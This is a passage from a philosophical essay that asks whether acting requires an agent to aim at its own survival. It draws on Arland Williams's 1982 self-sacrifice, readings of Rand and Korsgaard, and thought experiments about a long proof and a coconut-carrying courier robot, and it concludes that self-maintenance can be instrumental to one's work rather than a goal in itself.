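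In January 1982 an airliner crashed into the icy Potomac River in Washington. A rescue helicopter lowered a line to the few survivors in the water, and one of them, Arland Williams, passed it to others instead of using it. By the time the helicopter came back for him, he had gone under. Jonas can allow that Williams had goals, because he had a body that maintained itself, but the goal he acted on did not serve his survival. His case is a counterexample to the claim that every goal must be a means to staying alive.

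Followers of Rand disagree about cases like Williams's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many of the heroes in her novels risk their lives for what makes those lives worth living. In a debate published by Cato Unbound (2010), the philosopher Douglas Rasmussen rejected the reading of Rand that makes bare survival the ultimate end. He took "life" to mean life as the kind of thing one is. His reading can accommodate Williams, who may have thought that taking the line would mean living as someone he couldn't respect. But if a person can serve his "life" by dying, the claim that agents need to preserve their existence has become a claim about living well.

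Korsgaard can describe the case more naturally. She has written that violating one's deepest commitments may be, for practical purposes, as bad as death or worse. On her account, Williams kept himself unified as an agent by acting on a principle he accepted, even though he died as a result.

### An act, a project and an island

These cases suggest that the answer to the action question depends on how long the action must last. To perform a single act, a being must exist and stay organised until the act is finished. Williams could pass the line to someone else without aiming at his own preservation. At most, he needed to stay afloat and keep his purpose in mind for the few seconds it took.

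A long project is more demanding. Suppose Ruth's rational being needs 1,000 days to finish its proof, and each day it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down for good. Its chance of finishing is about 37 per cent. If looking after itself reduced the daily risk to one in ten thousand, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent, so it would have a strong instrumental reason to look after itself. But someone else could do the maintenance, as Bauby's nurses did for him, or the being could leave good notes and let another mathematician finish the proof. The architect Antoni Gaudí knew he wouldn't live to see his Barcelona church, the Sagrada Família, completed, and builders were still working on it nearly a century after his death.

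Over 1,000 days, the being also has to avoid failing as Jeremy does. If it dropped the proof whenever something else looked interesting, even a perfect battery wouldn't help it finish. Korsgaard's requirement is therefore harder to meet in a long project than in a single act, and meeting it takes more than staying intact.

Omar's claim is most nearly right for an agent that has open-ended work and nobody to recharge or repair it. Acting uses energy and causes wear, so the agent must detect at least some of the ways it is running down and do something about them. This requirement is close to Di Paolo's condition for adaptivity. But the agent needn't have its own survival as a goal. A bacterium manages by pursuing sugar, and an agent like the courier with next year's parcels to deliver could maintain itself for the sake of its work.

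Suppose someone leaves the courier on an uninhabited island with a full battery and instructions to carry coconuts from the beach to a hut for as long as it can. If it never looks for a way to recharge, it will stop within a day or so. Until then, it will still carry coconuts to the hut and go around the fallen trees in its way.
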